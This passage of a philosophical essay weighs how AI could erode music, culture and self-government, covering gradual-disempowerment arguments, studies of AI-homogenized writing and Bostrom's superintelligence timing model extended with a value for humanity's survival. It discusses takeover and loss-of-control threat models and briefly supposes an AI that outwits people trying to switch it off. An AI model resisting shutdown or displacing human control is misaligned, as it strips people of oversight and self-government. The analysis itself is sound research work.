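Habermas's objection to guaranteeing survival still applies even in this case. If everyone learned music as a child and gave it up as an adult, it would be hard to justify forcing them to play. But people can choose music only if someone has taught them enough to know what it is, and once the teaching has declined far enough, children no longer have that choice. Habermas's reasoning therefore supports keeping the arts and self-government alive at least enough that the next generation could take them up. This is less than Taylor wants, because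 it does not require that anyone *will* take them up, but it requires more than an archive. Hebrew became an everyday spoken language again after many centuries partly because Jews had never stopped praying and writing in it.

Habermas later became less willing to stay neutral. *Ruptured formalism*, a critical article in the journal Radical Philosophy, says that he "suddenly discovers" limits to how far philosophers should abstain from judging ways of life when the self-understanding of the whole species is at stake. This is not obviously inconsistent with his earlier neutrality, though the critic treats it as a reversal. Neutrality is a way of being fair to groups that want to live differently, so it matters less if nobody wants the outcome. But some people do want to upload their minds or hand the future to AI, and a government that forbade this would not be neutral between them and everyone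 else.

It is also unclear who could count as an heir. Appiah imagines solving Canada's problems by paying a group of unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on an island in the South Pacific. He says Quebeckers want their own descendants to carry it on, so this would not give them what they want.

But descent cannot be all that matters. Quebec sends immigrants' children to French schools because it hopes they will become French speakers too, and most Deaf people are not the children of Deaf parents. Both communities accept as heirs people they have taught and lived with, though Deaf culture usually expects those heirs to be deaf. By that standard, AIs that had grown up among people could also be heirs, which Handfield's view of artificial heirs allows.

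## How AI could remove valued features while people live on

AI could lead healthy, contented people to give up music and politics even if no AI system has the goal of harming anyone. People have sung through famines and wars, so it would take something unusual to stop them. Competition might do it, if people who spend nothing on music slowly come to own everything. AI systems might also take over making culture, make people's writing more and more alike, or do so much that human abilities fade from disuse.

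### Outgrown by people who only work

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Nick Bostrom, 2004) argues that we cannot assume evolution will go on producing things worth having just because it produced creatures who fall in love and make music. Bostrom calls this assumption the Panglossian view. Our ancestors' taste for dancing survived because it helped them to have children, or at least did not hinder them much, and neither has to remain true.

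Bostrom describes two kinds of agent. *Eudaemonic* agents spend some of their time and money on things that many people value for their own sake, such as art, games, love and conversation. *Fitness-maximizers* spend everything on growing and multiplying. If they compete freely, the fitness-maximizers will end up with almost all the resources. Bostrom is thinking mainly of uploaded minds, which could copy themselves quickly, so the fitness-maximizers might soon replace the eudaemonic agents. In one of his scenarios, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient software modules until no consciousness is left. In another, they remain conscious but do nothing except work.

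The same logic applies, more slowly, to people and companies that use AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups start out equally rich and each earns 5% a year on its wealth. One group reinvests all of it. The other spends two fifths of its income on festivals, choirs and long parliamentary debates, so it grows at 3% a year. After *t* years, the festival-goers' share of the total is

*share(t) = 1.03ᵗ / (1.03ᵗ + 1.05ᵗ)*

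They start with half. After 100 years they have about 13%, and after 240 years about 1%.

Nobody has taken the festival-goers' wealth, though, and after 240 years they are about 1,200 times as rich as when they started. They can afford better festivals than ever. They would be worse off only if they had to bid against the other group for something in fixed supply, such as land or political influence. For example, a choir may be unable to keep its hall if people with 99% of the world's wealth want the site for a data centre.

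The outcome also depends on how much the festivals cost. If the group spent only a twentieth of its income on them, it would grow at 4.75% a year and still have about 36% of the total after 240 years. Singing takes few resources, so it may survive competition for a long time. Self-government could be a much greater disadvantage, if a parliament takes a year to agree on something that a rival can settle in an afternoon using machines.

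Art can also benefit the people who make it. Bostrom notes that many human displays may have evolved as signals, since someone who dances well or tells good jokes is probably healthy and clever. But he worries that this benefit will not last either. For example, an employer who could test a worker's mind directly would not need to judge it by her jokes.

The model assumes that the two groups never mix, which is unrealistic for people, because the children of workaholics may well choose to live differently. AI-run companies might fit this assumption better, since their owners could program them to reinvest everything they earn. The model also assumes that competition remains unrestrained. People could safely ignore competition if a world government or a firm agreement between states held back the fastest-growing groups, or if territory were much easier to defend than to attack.

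Music lovers could also work as hard as possible now and put off singing until they had secured their share. This might work for a decade. If it took two hundred years, they would be relying on descendants who had never heard a choir to remember that the work was meant to let people sing.

### Who makes culture and who chooses it

People could stop making their own culture even if nobody outcompetes them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of which appeared as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Until now, culture has needed people to produce it and pass it on. It has also had to let them feed themselves, because a community whose customs prevented this would die out or change its ways. AI could remove both limits. Machines could write most of the songs and news, and many people might have AI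 friends and teachers. If machines also did all the necessary work, the economy would keep running even if people's customs had become terrible for them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded mostly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' labour, has little reason to represent those citizens. AI would also give the government unprecedented influence over culture, which could make it harder for citizens to organize. The researchers do not think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would be enough to prevent this, and they expect people's loss of power to be "global and permanent".

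The early stages could look quite ordinary. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with machines that work alone. Suppose one songwriter finishes ten songs a day with an assistant, while another finishes one a week without one. If the assistant's habits shape those ten songs, most new music will reflect those of machines, even though every record still has a human name on it.

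AI could change human culture without anyone intending it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) gives the example of an AI that persuades people to get vaccinated and also changes their attitudes to medical authority. AI moderators that calm online quarrels might likewise remove disagreements that would have led to new ideas.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins in culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. The paper claims that social media have already shown this by radicalizing politics and shifting elections, but it supports this sweeping claim with only one citation, from 2014.

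*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, accepts that culture will lose an old safeguard once nobody needs human workers, but disputes much of the rest of the argument. It argues that some people will still own shares and other assets, and that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to human owners, who can spend it on whatever books and films they like. People may therefore still control the demand for culture even if machines dominate the supply. People who fall for addictive entertainment will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing. The notes add that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them.

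This is a good objection to the prediction that machines will fill the world with culture that is bad for people. It is weaker if a small number of people own nearly everything, which the notes treat as a serious possibility, because their tastes would then account for most of the demand. The objection also does little to rule out a future in which contented people give up music. They could own every company and choose every song they hear without ever writing one, and since they would not be visibly doing badly, others would see little reason to avoid doing the same.

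In a more troubling version from the same notes, people who profit from handing things over to AI may adopt successionist ideas to justify it, as some AI developers may already do. They may also prefer assistants that don't tell them what they are losing. Others who still wanted the truth would tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence would shrink, much as the festival-goers' did.

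Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the change, such as people fighting back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812 in protest against power looms, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Writers in the American film industry went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that the change would be global, since the United States, the European Union and China have such different institutions.

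By his own account, the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. They were also defending their wages, and people notice lost wages at once. It is harder to imagine people rioting over the fact that each generation knows slightly fewer songs than the last. Differences between countries seem a better reason for doubt, because if even one country kept teaching its children to compose and argue, the others could relearn these skills from it.

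### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

People who keep writing may still start to write more alike. This would threaten particular cultures more than human capacities. For example, an Indian student who describes pizza instead of biryani still uses the ability to write, but leaves out a part of Indian culture.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment with 118 online workers, 60 from India and 58 from the United States, who had each lived in only one country. Each person wrote at least 50 words on a favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, and an email of at least 50 words asking for time off. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of them to see suggestions from the language model GPT-4o while typing. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food, and Christmas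 for festivals.

| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the essay that came from AI | 53% | 42% |
| Average share of suggestions accepted per task | 25% | 19% |
| Average time per task without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per task with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

The Indian essays tended to contain more text from AI than the American ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.27 (0 would mean that neither group tended to use more AI, and 1 that every Indian essay used more than every American one). The researchers also compared the essays' content by reading them and by measuring their similarity numerically. They concluded that the AI's suggestions had made Indian writing more like American writing and removed some of its cultural detail.

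They also report that Indians changed the suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), presumably because the suggestions fitted their lives less well. But the researchers drew 100 random samples from the same tasks, then used a test that treats each sample as independent evidence, which can make a tiny gap look significant. With so few writers, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

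Essays of 50 words, written for two dollars, are limited evidence about novels. On the other hand, 85% of the Indian writers had university degrees, and workers on a mainly Western website may know American culture better than most Indians do, so the effect could be larger in other groups. In a preliminary check, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, so its Western default matters most to writers who have not yet decided what to say.

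Earlier experiments mostly agree. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes several of them. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a language model. Doshi and Hauser gave story writers ideas from a model, and the stories became individually better but more alike. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in brainstorming, although each participant felt more productive. This convergence is hard to resist because every writer gains by accepting help, and the loss appears only when someone compares the whole group's work.

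How much AI makes people's work alike may depend on how they use it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) distinguishes students who ask AI to improve a pasted essay from those who ask for help structuring their argument. If only the first group's work comes out like everyone else's, the problem is that way of using AI rather than AI itself. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single assistant may pull many writers towards similar ideas, while several assistants with different roles could offer a wider range but might distract people.

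The way researchers measure sameness is also a problem. Software usually turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researcher calculates how closely each pair of embeddings points in the same direction, with a score of 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Liu used this method on about six million Reddit comments and found that conservative users, unlike liberals, began to sound more alike after late 2022, around when ChatGPT came out.

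Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that the result was mostly due to comment length. When they cut the same long comments to different lengths, the average score rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, a rise eight times as large as the change Liu had reported. When they replaced every comment in their sample with a random one of about the same length, regardless of topic, 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, which had looked like a change in what people were saying. After they corrected for length, the difference disappeared.

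The mistake is most likely to occur in studies that follow texts over time. It probably doesn't explain the result of the experiment with Indian and American writers, because their essays were of similar length. So there is fair evidence from experiments that AI makes short pieces of writing more alike, but much weaker evidence that it has made writing on the internet more alike.

Sameness can also be superficial. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often have to pick an arbitrary number to start a random process, and more and more of them pick 42, an old programmers' joke from a comic novel by Douglas Adams. The code became more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants were solving problems in more similar ways. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*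 also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that the writing became simpler and more uniform while the core content stayed the same. These findings are reassuring about code and perhaps about science, but less so about poetry, because most of a poem's value is in its wording.

### Abilities that nobody needs

Most people who once knew a dozen phone numbers by heart now know two or three, and few of them mind. They might mind more if their ability to reason carefully declined in the same way.

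For Elon University's *Being Human in 2035*, Anderson and Rainie (2025) asked experts how AI would affect 12 human traits over the next decade, and 301 people answered at least one question. They expected mostly negative change in nine: social and emotional intelligence, deep thinking, trust in shared values, confidence in one's own abilities, empathy and moral judgment, mental wellbeing, sense of agency, sense of identity and purpose, and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. On deep thinking, 50% expected more negative change than positive, 21% more positive than negative, 21% an even mix, and 7% little or no change.

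One respondent, the psychologist Russell Poldrack, explained how the decline might happen. Most people usually find mental effort unpleasant, so they will avoid it when a machine can reason for them, and their ability to reason will waste away from disuse.

The survey is weak evidence that he is right. Anderson and Rainie invited more than 2,000 people from their own database, and at most about 15% took part. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The researchers call the survey nonscientific. Many respondents are experts on technology or policy rather than on how minds change, and all of them were guessing about 2035.

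The same people were less pessimistic about the effect on being human as a whole. Half expected roughly equal changes for better and worse, 23% expected changes mostly for the worse, and 16% mostly for the better. This is consistent with their other answers, since someone may believe that more curiosity would partly make up for shallower thinking.

People also keep doing some things that machines do better. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for many years, yet millions of people still play chess. They play because they enjoy it, and the game never served a practical need. Serving on a town council, by contrast, is often tedious, and many people do it mainly because somebody has to. Disuse may therefore threaten self-government more than it threatens music.

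### What "superhuman" leaves out

People might also let an ability go because they have come to think it matters little. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) fears that talk of "superhuman" AI encourages this. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she argues that today's systems feel no pain, joy or love and have no sense of their place in the world, and she describes an AI tool as "dark inside". To call such a tool superhuman, we have to compare it with people on speed and accuracy alone. Vallor thinks that leaving out everything else people do leads us to value our own agency less.

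At a conference in September 2023, she raised this with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns that humans could lose control to superhuman AI. She asked him how a machine without empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She shares his concern about putting powerful, unreliable systems in charge of infrastructure and weapons, but thinks he could make the case without the word "superhuman".

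Bengio could answer that by "superhuman" he means only better than humans at something. Calling a chess program superhuman at chess does not imply that it is a higher form of life. A machine that could outwit everyone who tried to switch it off would be just as dangerous whether or not it felt anything. Vallor also assumes that AI systems are not conscious, and a functionalist would want an argument for that.

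Vallor's point about measurement does not depend on either dispute. A school that judges pupils only by tasks a machine can do will struggle to explain why it should teach them at all. This would be even harder now, because AI systems have become far more capable since she wrote.

But it is hard to show that a word changes how people see themselves, and they might react the opposite way. Poldrack can imagine people valuing empathy and human connection more once machines have made expertise easy to get. He worries that they will instead take pride in their bodies and see physical feats and violence as what sets humans apart.

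### Te reo Māori, Manx and Go

AI can also help people keep and extend what they value. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech for it in ten days. The broadcaster trained its own speech-recognition system on the recordings and kept control of them. Communities whose languages have few speakers can rarely afford to have hundreds of hours of speech transcribed by hand. Cheap tools also slightly weaken Bostrom's argument, because a tradition that needs fewer resources to maintain leaves more for growth.

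The game of Go offers some evidence that AI need not make people's choices more alike or weaken their skills through disuse. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined decades of professional games and found that players made better and more novel decisions after programs had overtaken the best humans. But these players had an unusually good reason to learn from the programs, because they still had to win without them, whereas someone who lets an assistant write all her emails has no such reason.

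New tools have produced new arts before. Photography took work away from portrait painters, but it also became an art of its own. The AI-assisted stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were individually better. A person who cannot play an instrument can now use AI to turn a tune in her head into a finished song, though she may never learn to play.

Translation software is harder to judge, because it can help a small language while also making it less necessary. In June 2024, Google added 110 languages to its translation service, including Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man. Manx speakers can now read foreign news in Manx, but other islanders can also read Manx texts without learning the language. The last of the original native speakers died in 1974. Islanders revived Manx by learning it from the remaining speakers and from recordings and teaching it to their children, decades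 before Google could translate it.

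## How to weigh the loss against lives saved by faster progress

An AI powerful enough to end human self-government might also be able to cure cancer. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, so anyone who would delay such an AI to protect human culture has to ask how many deaths that protection would be worth. Frick and Cohen both decline to say how strong our reasons to preserve valuable things are. But even without a figure, whoever decides when to build the AI will be trading lives against those things.

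### Surgery and Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want someone to launch a superintelligence. He thinks launching one is more like risky heart surgery than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. The operation may kill the patient, but without it he will probably die within months, and if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. People alive today are in a similar position, because ageing will kill those of us who don't die of something else first.

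His simplest model offers two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

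*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 more years to 60, the limit would be 33%, which is still well above most forecasts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but that researchers consider other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control, significantly more likely.

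### How long to wait

In reality, we could also launch later, after researchers had made the AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the average person's expected years of life, if the launch comes after *t* years, is

*E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁*

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second counts the years after it for those still alive, if it goes well. The death rate is *m₀* (1/40 a year) before the launch and *m₁* (1/1,400) afterwards. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p₀* and falls at rate *r* as safety research advances, so waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens.

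This formula implies that, if waiting is worthwhile at all, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to a level that doesn't depend on where it started. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that level is about 19%, which takes 9.4 years to reach from 50% and 13.8 years from 80%. One commenter calculated that if the risk fell by only 5% a year, the best time to launch under the model would be at a risk of 32%. These odds are alarming, but launching at them maximizes the average life expectancy of people alive today.

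Bostrom then adds complications to the model. The table shows the best delay in four versions, with the risk falling by 10% a year in each.

| | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
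| The same, with diminishing returns to extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting, or caring less about more distant years, reduces the value of the centuries after a successful launch, so people should wait longer. If life would be better after launch, they should wait less. Diminishing returns reflect that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. These factors change the delays by no more than a few years here, but in the model it can be best to wait for centuries, or never launch, if the risk is high and safety hardly improves.

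Bostrom distinguishes a delay before the AI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the real system to study, and then to slow down. A short pause at that point would achieve more than a longer one earlier, so he recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it.

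How long to wait also depends on people's ages. A woman of 85 has much less time left than her grandson, so she has more to gain from an early launch. She may still prefer to wait for his sake, but he may want to hurry for hers, and Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out. Ordinary medicine could also make waiting less dangerous. If we knew it would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, a delay of 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does today.

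All these models count only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work, but notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower existential risk. He opens the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by advising readers not to fixate on the numbers, and says that choosing the best timeline overall would require weighing other important factors.

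### Adding the loss of humanity

His models don't distinguish between eight billion people dying one after another, with children to follow them, and eight billion people dying with nobody left. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) suggests a reason to treat these differently. People who aren't purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but this doesn't hedge against everyone dying.

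We can add the missing term ourselves. What follows is only an illustration and not part of Bostrom's paper. Let *V* be the badness of losing humanity itself, in addition to the deaths, measured in years of life per living person. If *V* is 40, the end of humanity is as bad, on top of the deaths, as everyone alive losing another 40 years. Launching now then beats never launching if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 − xV > 40*

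which is the same as

*x < 1,360 / (1,400 + V)*

The table shows the highest acceptable risk for several values of *V*. The last column repeats the calculation for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to people's lives.

| *V* (years per living person) | Limit if people then live 1,400 years | Limit if people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% |
| 40 | 94% | 20% |
| 1,400 | 49% | 1.4% |
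| 12,200 | 10% | 0.16% |
| 134,600 | 1% | 0.015% |

If launching AI would give people 1,400 years of life, caring a little about humanity barely changes the risk we should accept. To bring the limit on that risk down to 10%, we would have to think the loss of humanity about 300 times as bad as everyone losing the 40 years they have left. If AI would add only 20 years, 3.5 times as bad (a *V* of 140) is enough. People who disagree about whether to launch may therefore disagree mostly about how much AI-driven medicine would extend life.

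The term *V* also helps with a puzzle that a commenter put to Bostrom. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the share of people who die. Under the model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live 1,400 years, which is horrifying. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and does not make a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance. But the commenter pointed out that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble on everyone's lives is worse than the lottery, since some people are certain to survive the lottery and could have children. *V* makes the gamble worse, even though the expected years of life are the same in both.

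So far, humanity is lost only if everyone dies. But the valued features of humanity could also vanish while people live on in comfort. Suppose this happens in 30% of the futures that people survive, that it is just as great a loss as *V*, and that the risk of everyone dying is 5%. The chance of losing *V* is then 5% plus 30% of the other 95%, or 33.5%. Launching beats never launching only if

*0.95 × 1,400 − 0.335V > 40*

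so *V* has to be below about 3,850. If the valued features were sure to survive whenever people did, it could be as high as 25,800. In this example, 85% of the expected loss of *V* comes from futures in which nobody is killed.

The 30% figure is invented, and someone who thinks humanity survives as long as the species does would leave it out. People might also take up music and politics again after a few centuries, which would make the loss smaller than *V*. But a developer who worried only about killing people would ignore most of the risk counted in this calculation.

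### What the calculation assumes

The biggest assumption is that we can measure the loss of humanity in years of life. Another is that the alternative to launching superintelligence now is never launching it, which few people want. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to favour building it eventually.

If we add *V* to the timing formula instead, the best choice is usually to delay. In Bostrom's basic model, with an initial risk of 5% that falls by 10% a year, launching at once is best. Adding *V* makes some delay better if *V* is above about 4,700. If *V* is 12,200, the best delay is about nine years, by which time the risk is below 2% and a fifth of the people now alive have died. With an initial risk of 50%, adding the same *V* lengthens the best delay from about nine years to about 37, so anyone who accepts this value must also accept that three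 fifths of the people now alive would die before the launch.

The calculation also assumes that humanity is safe if nobody launches. It isn't, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still end it, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could help prevent these. Suppose there is a probability *y* that humanity will end anyway without superintelligence, and that a successful launch removes this danger. If we ignore the years of life that such a disaster would cost people now alive, the limit becomes

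*x < (1,360 + yV) / (1,400 + V)*

If *V* is 134,600 and *y* is 5%, the limit rises from 1% to about 6%. As *V* grows, the limit approaches *y*. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would launch whenever launching was less dangerous than not launching, so valuing humanity more is not always a reason to go slower.

Finally, the model contains no outcome worse than death, and several commenters on Bostrom's paper objected to this. One warned that an AI obeying a few powerful people could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a realistic danger, even someone who doesn't value humanity as such should accept less risk than the table suggests.

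### How large V could be

The size of *V* depends heavily on why we value humanity, and Scheffler's argument suggests a small *V*. If extinction made people's lives worthless because nobody would carry on their projects, the most a 35-year-old could lose this way is the value of the 35 years she has lived, since the model already counts the years she loses by dying. A *V* of 35 leaves the limit at about 95%. Scheffler may be right that the value of present lives depends on a human future, but this cannot justify much delay if superintelligence offers everyone 1,400 years.

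A person-affecting theorist can more easily weigh the loss in futures where people survive. If living without self-government made life half as good, each person would lose the equivalent of 700 years out of 1,400. Never launching would still be worse for them, because the remaining 700 years are far more than the 40 they would have without a launch.

On the Total View, the loss is enormous. Schubert and colleagues quote an older estimate by Bostrom that humanity's potential is at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. If those lives last 80 years, that is about 100 million years of life for each person now alive, and the highest acceptable risk is around one in 74,000. But on this view the loss consists of missing happy lives, so Barnett, who thinks the usual case for delay relies on a preference for our own species, would subtract any happy lives the AIs had after taking over. This could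 reduce the loss to almost nothing.

Frick's and Cohen's views fall somewhere in between, but we can't tell from either one exactly where. One way to test a proposed value is to apply it to a more familiar choice. If *V* is 12,200, extinction would be equivalent to each living person losing 12,240 years, including the 40 they would lose by dying. It would then be worth everyone on Earth giving up a year of life to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 12,240. I doubt many people would agree to this, though some would. Those who wouldn't may just find it hard to take such a small probability seriously.

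### How people judge extinction

In the experiment by Schubert and colleagues described earlier, the first difference is between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people, and the second is between that catastrophe and one that kills everyone. Someone who thinks the second difference is greater finds extinction uniquely bad. The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question, and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The shares in the table cover only participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

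| Version | Chose the second difference, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

With some assumptions, we can translate these answers into values of *V*. If each person who dies loses 40 years of life, the first difference is 80% of 40, or 32 years per person. The second is 20% of 40, or 8 years, plus *V*. Extinction is therefore uniquely bad in this sense if *V* is more than 24. About three quarters of the British participants who read the plain version answered as if *V* were less than that. With a *V* that low, they could accept a risk of extinction above 95% in exchange for 1,400 years of life.

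Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. That would explain why a brief reminder of those consequences doubled the share of participants in both countries who chose the second difference, between a catastrophe with survivors and extinction, as the greater one. Participants who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to choose it. But the reminder included the claim that there would be "no future for humanity" after extinction, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

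The version about sterility is also hard to interpret. Nobody dies in it, so the first difference is much smaller, and a lower *V* is enough to make the second difference greater. So the higher share who chose the second difference doesn't show that these participants valued humanity more than the others did. Similarly, people may choose the second difference for zebras mostly because they care less about individual zebras.

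The researchers also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who read the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 37% of a sample of Oxford students. But this answer shows only that a person's *V* is above 24. Someone whose *V* is 30 would give the same answer as someone whose *V* is 30 million, and all the difficult decisions depend on where *V* falls in that range.

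Coleman and colleagues came closer to asking about a price. The median American in their survey thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risks, and guessed that it spends 2%. We would need to know how much risk people expected the money to remove before concluding that they place a high value on humanity.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, researchers asked one group how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Another group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5%. This difference suggests that people don't have a settled idea of how bad extinction would be. A short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes did not make people give extinction a higher priority.

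We probably can't get a value for *V* from these surveys. They also concern extinction in general, so they don't show whether people would mind less if AI carried on in humanity's place.

### What people's behaviour reveals

Barnett argues that behaviour is better evidence of what people value than survey answers are. If people cared much more about humanity's long-term survival than about their own lives, he says, they would save a huge part of their income for future generations. Instead, they spend most of it on themselves and their children. He accepts that people have a separate preference for humanity to continue, but he doesn't think it is strong enough to outweigh their interest in their own survival. He thinks people alive today have good reason to want faster progress if the risk of extinction from AI is below about 15%.

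One reply is that saving money does almost nothing to keep humanity alive. A medieval farmer who put aside half his grain for the people of 2026 would have gone hungry without making our extinction any less likely. People's savings therefore show that they expect to have little influence over humanity's survival, which they may still care about a great deal. The reply's proponent expects that people would vote against gaining a few years of life in exchange for a much higher chance of extinction.

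In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, another commenter cited falling birth rates across the world, and emissions that keep rising despite decades of climate debate, as further evidence for Barnett's side. Someone else answered that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on amenities for people alive now, and often leave large debts to later generations.

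Most of this evidence shows that people care less about future generations than about themselves, which nobody in the discussion denied. It doesn't show that they would be indifferent to extinction. A couple who have one child instead of three are not choosing human extinction, because they expect other people to have children.

But Barnett's argument still works if people care about humanity. In the simple model, someone who cares as much about humanity as about her own remaining 40 years (*V* = 40) should still accept a risk of up to 94%. She would prefer never launching at a 5% risk only if she cared more than 600 times as much about humanity as about those 40 years. If we accept the 1,400 years and the other assumptions, Barnett is probably right that few people's ordinary preferences are that strong. But I suspect most people would trust their horror at the gamble more than the assumptions.

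### Weighing without a price

If no value of *V* seems right, perhaps we shouldn't look for one. We could instead treat humanity's survival as a constraint on what we may do in pursuit of other goods. Most of us think, for example, that doctors may never kill a healthy man for his organs, so we don't ask how many patients' lives would justify it.

An absolute constraint against risking humanity would be impossible to follow, because every option carries some risk, including never building superintelligence. A more practical constraint would forbid launching above a fixed level of risk, such as 1%. In the simple model, this gives the same answer as a *V* of 134,600, but the answers differ if the benefits change. If people could expect to live 2,800 years instead of 1,400, the same *V* would allow a risk of 2%, while the constraint would still forbid anything above 1%. A constraint therefore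 offers some protection against people who promise greater and greater benefits. But someone still has to choose the level, and it is hard to see how they could do so without considering what people would give up because of it.

Coleman and colleagues mention a stricter approach, the *lexical precautionary principle*. A lexical rule could compare options by their risk of catastrophe and consider other benefits only to break a tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same. We would have to delay a cure for cancer by a century if that made extinction less likely by one in a billion. Hardly anyone lives like this. Parents who would do almost anything to keep their children alive still drive them to the beach, despite the small risk of a fatal crash.

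A second alternative is to treat years of life and the survival of humanity as incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Suppose we are sure that *V* is at least 1,000 and at most 50,000, but think that no figure in between is more correct than the others. The limit is then 57% at the lowest figure and 2.6% at the highest. Above 57% we should not launch, whichever figure we use, and below 2.6% launching is better than never launching. Between these, neither choice would be a mistake. An extra year of life for everyone would not make launching the better choice, just as one more paper would not have made Einstein a greater genius than Bach. This seems to me a more accurate description of what most people believe than any single number, but it gives no answer for the 5% forecast, which falls inside the range.

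Bostrom suggests a third approach in his replies to commenters. He says he would not argue that his paper's person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered, but that it could be one "caucus" in a moral parliament. Someone unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how plausible she finds it, and the delegates bargain with one another. Delegates who care only about people alive today might agree to a longer pause in return for much more funding for research on ageing. Bargaining, unlike a simple vote, protects a minority that cares intensely about one thing, and it does not require any delegate to measure the value of music in years of life.

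The parliament has its own problems. We have to decide how many seats each theory gets, and the outcome may depend on the bargaining rules. It also works only if every theory is represented, and one commenter complained, jokingly, that Bostrom's paper considers only one. Bostrom defends this on the grounds that philosophers often work out the implications of one view at a time, and that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view. This is reasonable, provided that readers remember which view the paper assumes.

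### Whether to ask everyone first

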